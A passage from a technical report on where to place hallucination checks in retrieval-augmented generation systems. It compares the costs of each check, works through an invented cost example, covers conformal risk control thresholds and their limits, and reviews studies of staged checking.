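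The missing records matter even more for systems that search repeatedly. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue for evaluating the whole sequence of searches and reasoning, not just the final answer. Outsiders could do this only if the company running the system disclosed that sequence.

Results from law and news may not carry over to medicine, customer service or search within a company, where the documents and questions differ. An operator in those fields can log each question, the exact passages supplied to the model and the answer, and have experts check a sample. The operator could then use those records to test most of the predictors that outsiders cannot.

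## How to divide checks between the question, the documents and the answer

An operator with complete logs can measure how well each predictor works, but must still decide where to use limited computation and staff time. A system can run a check when the question arrives, after retrieval, while the model writes the answer, or after it finishes. Later checks can use more evidence, but they leave fewer easy ways to fix a problem.

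### Four points for a check

| Check | What it can use | What it must miss | Cost and delay | Actions still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, before retrieval | Wording of the question | Gaps in the documents and all errors in writing | Milliseconds for a small classifier | Ask the user, reword the question, skip later checks |
| Question with its documents | Retrieval scores and the text itself | Misreading and overriding | Almost nothing for scores, a model call for a sufficiency judge | Search again, abstain |
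| Internal signals during writing | Token probabilities, hidden states, the answer so far | False documents | From almost nothing to more than 20 seconds, with access to the model | Change the next word, search again, stop |
| Answer against documents | Every claim and every passage | False or outdated documents | From about 0.1 seconds to several seconds | Correct or delete a claim, warn the user, abstain |

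Even simple checks differ widely in how long they take. vLLM (2025), a project that develops open-source software for running language models, published timings for its checker, HaluGate. A classifier that reads only the question takes a median of 12 milliseconds, and the full set of checks takes 76. vLLM estimates that GPT-4 as a judge would take 2 to 5 seconds and cost 1 to 3 cents per answer. HaluGate is slower on long documents, where detection alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000. Used alone, its detector misses nearly half of the hallucinated tokens, and about a third of its flags are wrong.

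Among internal signals, perplexity takes almost no time to compute, while TPA takes about 20 seconds per answer. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) note in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that methods based on internal states mainly suit in-house teams.

A check during writing can stop an error before later words build on it. *LettucePrevent* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, describes a detector that can intervene before the model finalises a token. A version that checks only numbers, by pattern matching, cut numeric hallucinations by more than 60% in every model tested. The learned detector significantly reduced hallucinations, by 26.6%, only in the model that splits text into tokens the way Llama 3.1 does. If the number check only looks for the same figure in the documents, it would still accept 116 metres as the height of the Eiffel Tower, because that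 figure appears in them.

The system can still repair an answer after generating it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), one method replaces an unsupported claim with the most similar piece of source text, and deletes the claim if the replacement also fails the check.

### The case for each priority

Problems with the question are the quickest to fix, because the system has not yet done any other work. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar without an internet connection. On a tablet's main processor, a search takes about 1.7 seconds and a complete answer takes about 43. Rewording a question and searching again before the model writes therefore takes far less time than writing a second answer.

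Two questions about the same pregnant patient illustrate the possible benefit. One mentioned "severe nausea", and the system retrieved a passage that named suitable drugs. The other used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", and the system retrieved a definition and a student exercise, even though the collection still contained the right passage. The second answer said the patient would be given an antiemetic but didn't name one.

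Errors can also become harder to detect as a system processes them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows 346 planted errors through a chain of four AI agents. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them in the first agent's text but only 50.9% in the last agent's. This drop is a good reason to check intermediate text in systems that search repeatedly. It is a weaker reason to check questions, because the errors were in text that the agents passed on.

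Checks on the documents should take priority because the documents determine whether a supported answer is possible. For 10.6% of the questions based on Kenyan clinical cases in *MAM-AI*, none of seven retrievers found a passage rated complete and specific, and a better writing model could not supply the missing support.

Retrieval scores, however, which require the least computation of the document checks, performed poorly in the same system. They separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of 0.72. The strictest cutoff kept 11% of the passages, most of which still lacked a complete, specific answer. It also discarded about three quarters of the passages that had one. In a test of 300 questions with another model, the scores had an AUROC of 0.50 for predicting whether retrieval would help or hurt the answer. A useful document check probably has to evaluate the text itself,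 as a sufficiency judge does.

Retrieving better documents does not guarantee better answers. A new retriever in *MAM-AI* raised the share of relevant passages from 27.0% to 39.6%, but the share of key facts that appeared in the answers stayed at about 12.5%.

The reason to check the finished answer is that only the answer contains the claims that need support. In one test in *MAM-AI*, the models received passages already rated as complete and specific, so a perfect document check would have approved every case. Gemma 4 still contradicted or went beyond the passages in 2.6% to 3.6% of its answers, depending on the prompt. Gemma 3n, an older small model, did so in 6.3% to 6.7%.

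These rates are probably too low, because they count only errors that a first detector flagged. When GPT-5 read samples of 50 unflagged answers, the results implied rates of 19% to 54% for Gemma 4. *MAM-AI* treats these higher figures as unreliable, partly because they include sound medical advice that was not in the passages, though such advice is still unsupported by the definition used here.

### Extra errors caught for each unit of cost

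TPA's attribution shares might suggest another way to divide a budget. If the question accounted for 30% of the probability of an answer's words, an operator might give it 30% of the checks. But the question can strongly influence every answer, good or bad, without indicating which ones are bad. A better basis is the net value of each additional check:

net value = extra errors caught × cost of a missed error − cost of the check − cost of false alarms

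Checks can overlap, so one that works alone may add little to another. Hintsanen also tested an automatic gate that combined three signals: agreement among repeated answers, stability when the question was reworded, and word overlap with the documents. The gate required about four answers per question instead of one. When it was used alone, the rate of answers that the models should have withheld fell from 30–50% to 18–24%. But the instruction to abstain had already eliminated these answers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the gate caught nothing more on the 50 main questions. It was much more useful for GPT-3.5-turbo in the test without documents, where it reduced the number of questions answered from 38 to none.

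An invented example shows how to compare checks. A system writes 10,000 answers, 500 of them unsupported. A screen of the questions and documents selects 3,000 cases, including 300 of the 500. A separate check then compares answers with the documents and catches 80% of the unsupported answers it reads.

| Answers checked | Unsupported answers among them | Caught | Caught per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
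| 3,000 selected | 300 | 240 | 80 |
| Other 7,000 | 200 | 160 | 23 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 40 |

Checking a selected answer is worth about three and a half times as much as checking an unselected one. Whether the unselected answers are worth checking depends on the cost of a missed error. The table shows the combined cost of the checks and the remaining errors if each answer check costs one unit and the screen is free.

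| Cost of a missed error | No checks | Check the 3,000 | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 5,000 | 5,600 | 11,000 |
| 30 units | 15,000 | 10,800 | 13,000 |
| 100 units | 50,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

Checking the selected answers is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than 3,000/240 = 12.5 units. Checking the rest is worthwhile when it costs more than 7,000/160, or about 44 units. A travel company might accept some wrong tower heights and check only the selected answers, while a hospital would have good reason to check every drug dose. If the screen cost a tenth of a unit per question, selective checking would be the cheapest option only when a missed error costs between about 17 and 37.5 units. Above that, it would be cheaper to check everything without the screen.

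This screen selects 60% of the unsupported answers and 28% of the supported ones. That is realistic, because it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, similar to what Tian and colleagues' retrieval measures could achieve. If the system abstained on every selected question instead of checking the answers, it would lose 2,700 supported answers to avoid 300 unsupported ones.

The calculation assumes that the answer check catches 80% of the errors in both groups. But the errors left after a document screen would tend to be ones the model made despite having good documents, such as misreadings. The answer check might catch a larger or smaller share of these, so an operator should measure its catch rate separately in each group.

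### What false alarms add to the cost

Now suppose the answer check also wrongly flags 20% of the supported answers it reads.

| Answers checked | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 selected | 240 | 540 | 31% |
| Other 7,000 | 160 | 1,360 | 11% |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |

When the system checks every answer, only 400 of its 2,300 flags are correct. If a person reviews each flag at a cost of 10 units, checking the selected answers is worthwhile only when a missed error costs more than 45 units. For the remaining answers, the cost of review raises this threshold from 44 to about 139 units. The cost of handling flags can therefore matter more than the cost of the check.

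A second, more accurate check of only the flagged answers can reduce false alarms. In *MAM-AI*, between 36% and 57% of the first detector's flags were correct, so GPT-5 rechecked each flagged answer to separate real errors from omissions and refusals. If a second check in the invented case kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 90% of the false alarms, 360 correct flags and 190 false ones would remain, so 65% would be correct. The system would catch 40 fewer errors and need 2,300 additional checks.

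### Setting a threshold

Most checks produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger an action. The operator should choose this threshold using labelled answers outside the detector's training data, then measure the error rate on a separate set. If the operator uses the same answers for both, the threshold will look better than it is, because it partly fits chance patterns in those answers.

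*Conformal risk control* builds in a margin for chance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n labelled examples and a rule that becomes stricter as a setting λ rises. For a RAG system, let the loss Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if the system would show unsupported answer i, and 0 if it would withhold the answer or the answer is supported. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

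[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate. The added 1 treats the next answer as if it were an error. With 999 labelled answers and an α of 2%, the operator would choose the least strict threshold that shows at most 19 unsupported answers, because (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. The method then guarantees

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ)] ≤ α

This means the chance of showing an unsupported answer to the next question is at most 2%, averaged over possible sets of labelled answers and possible next questions. The chance can be higher for a particular threshold or type of question. The 2% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so if the system shows only half of its answers, up to 4% of the answers users see could be unsupported.

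The basic method requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss for any example. The share of errors among the answers shown does not meet this condition, because a stricter threshold can remove good answers while keeping a bad one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that don't meet it. *CARE* (2026) applies the basic method to hallucinations in medical summaries, but controls omissions with a different procedure because it has to choose two settings together.

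A guarantee may also require the system to decline many questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit for any method that must keep the error rate among the answers shown at or below α, when the rate before any abstention is μ:

minimum share withheld = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the invented case, μ is 5%. Even a perfect check would have to withhold at least 3.1% of the answers to reduce it to 2%, and the imperfect check above would have to withhold about 19.5%. In Kotte's tests on Natural Questions, models without retrieval were wrong about 80% of the time, so reducing their error rate to 10% would require withholding at least 78% of their answers.

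### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled answers and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions, or if the operator changes the documents, the instructions or the model. When Kotte applied thresholds to datasets other than the ones used to set them, 14 of 16 transfers missed the target. In these tests, the error rate on the new data before any abstention was above the target, so the system would have had to abstain on many questions to meet it.

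Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found similar problems when models had reference texts. Their system splits an answer into claims and removes those with low scores. Results could fall below the target when they set the threshold on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to claims from other models, especially for mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

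Including enough false claims in the calibration data brought the system back to its target, but it then removed every claim from many more answers. An empty answer counts as factual under this guarantee, so operators should report the share of answers that still contain at least one claim. If a language-model judge supplies the labels, the guarantee covers only the errors the judge detects.

### Tests of staged checking

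HaluGate uses a question check to decide whether an answer check is necessary. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) gives its expected cost per question as

cost = question check + p × (answer detector + k × explainer)

where p is the share of questions that call for facts and k is the average number of flagged spans. The explainer is an entailment model that checks each span against the documents. In practice, 40% to 60% of questions skip the answer check, so the method saves about half of that check's cost. The earlier vLLM article claimed a 72.2% gain from skipping about 35% of questions, which does not follow unless the skipped checks would have been unusually expensive. With its median times and one flagged span per answer, the average would fall from 63 to 53 milliseconds, a saving of 16%.

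Most of the requests that HaluGate's question check skips are for things like poems and code. A chatbot that answers questions from a guidebook would receive few of these, so skipping them would save little. The check also does not predict which factual answers will be unsupported.

In *BalanceRAG*, Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which the model first answers from memory. If that answer is too uncertain, the system retrieves documents and tries again. If the second answer is also too uncertain, the system abstains. The researchers used a statistical test to set both uncertainty thresholds together so that, with a chosen probability, the error rate among accepted answers stays below a target.

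On TriviaQA, with a target error rate of 15%, Qwen2.5-3B answered 30% of questions from memory and another 65% with documents. Llama-3.1-8B answered 59% from memory and 40% with documents. Both models had an error rate of 14.0%. Capping retrieval at 50% for Qwen2.5-3B reduced the share of questions it answered from 95% to 86%. But the cap seems to cover only accepted answers. The system abstains only after trying retrieval, so it must have searched for about 61% of the questions.

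The benefit also depended on the dataset. In the main comparison on Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, a system that always retrieved gave at least as many correct answers at every target. The published savings leave out the computation needed to estimate uncertainty, although semantic entropy, the default measure, requires several sampled answers. The thresholds control incorrect answers, not unsupported ones, so this design suits an operator who cares more about whether answers are correct than whether the documents support them.

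Another approach is to call a second model only when the first seems uncertain. In *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), each additional call improved hallucination detection when the second model was stronger than the first. When the second model was weaker, detection improved up to a point and then got worse as calls increased.

Checking an answer also takes more computation when the answer makes more claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), GPT-5.4 writes and corrects answers, while GPT-4.1-mini splits them into claims and checks each one at about a twentieth of the cost. Splitting and checking still accounted for most of the text the models processed, with more than 63 million input tokens in the full experiment. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) reduces this processing by having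 a large model read only the short answer. A 435-million-parameter model then compares each claim with up to 31 pieces of the source, so an answer with ten claims could need 310 quick comparisons.

Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or outperformed language models at scoring claims, and they report that the small models used less than a hundredth of the computation. However, their estimates for a single run imply that gpt-oss-20b uses about 29 times as much computation as their smallest checker. The reported difference of more than a hundredfold would fit the language model scoring each claim five times, as it did in some of their tests.

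None of these studies gives a prompt-side check and a document-side check the same budget and compares how many unsupported answers each prevents. Tian and colleagues come closest, with some predictors that run before the model answers and others that run after. They describe the later ones as slightly slower, but they do not give both kinds the same budget or predict whether an answer is unsupported.
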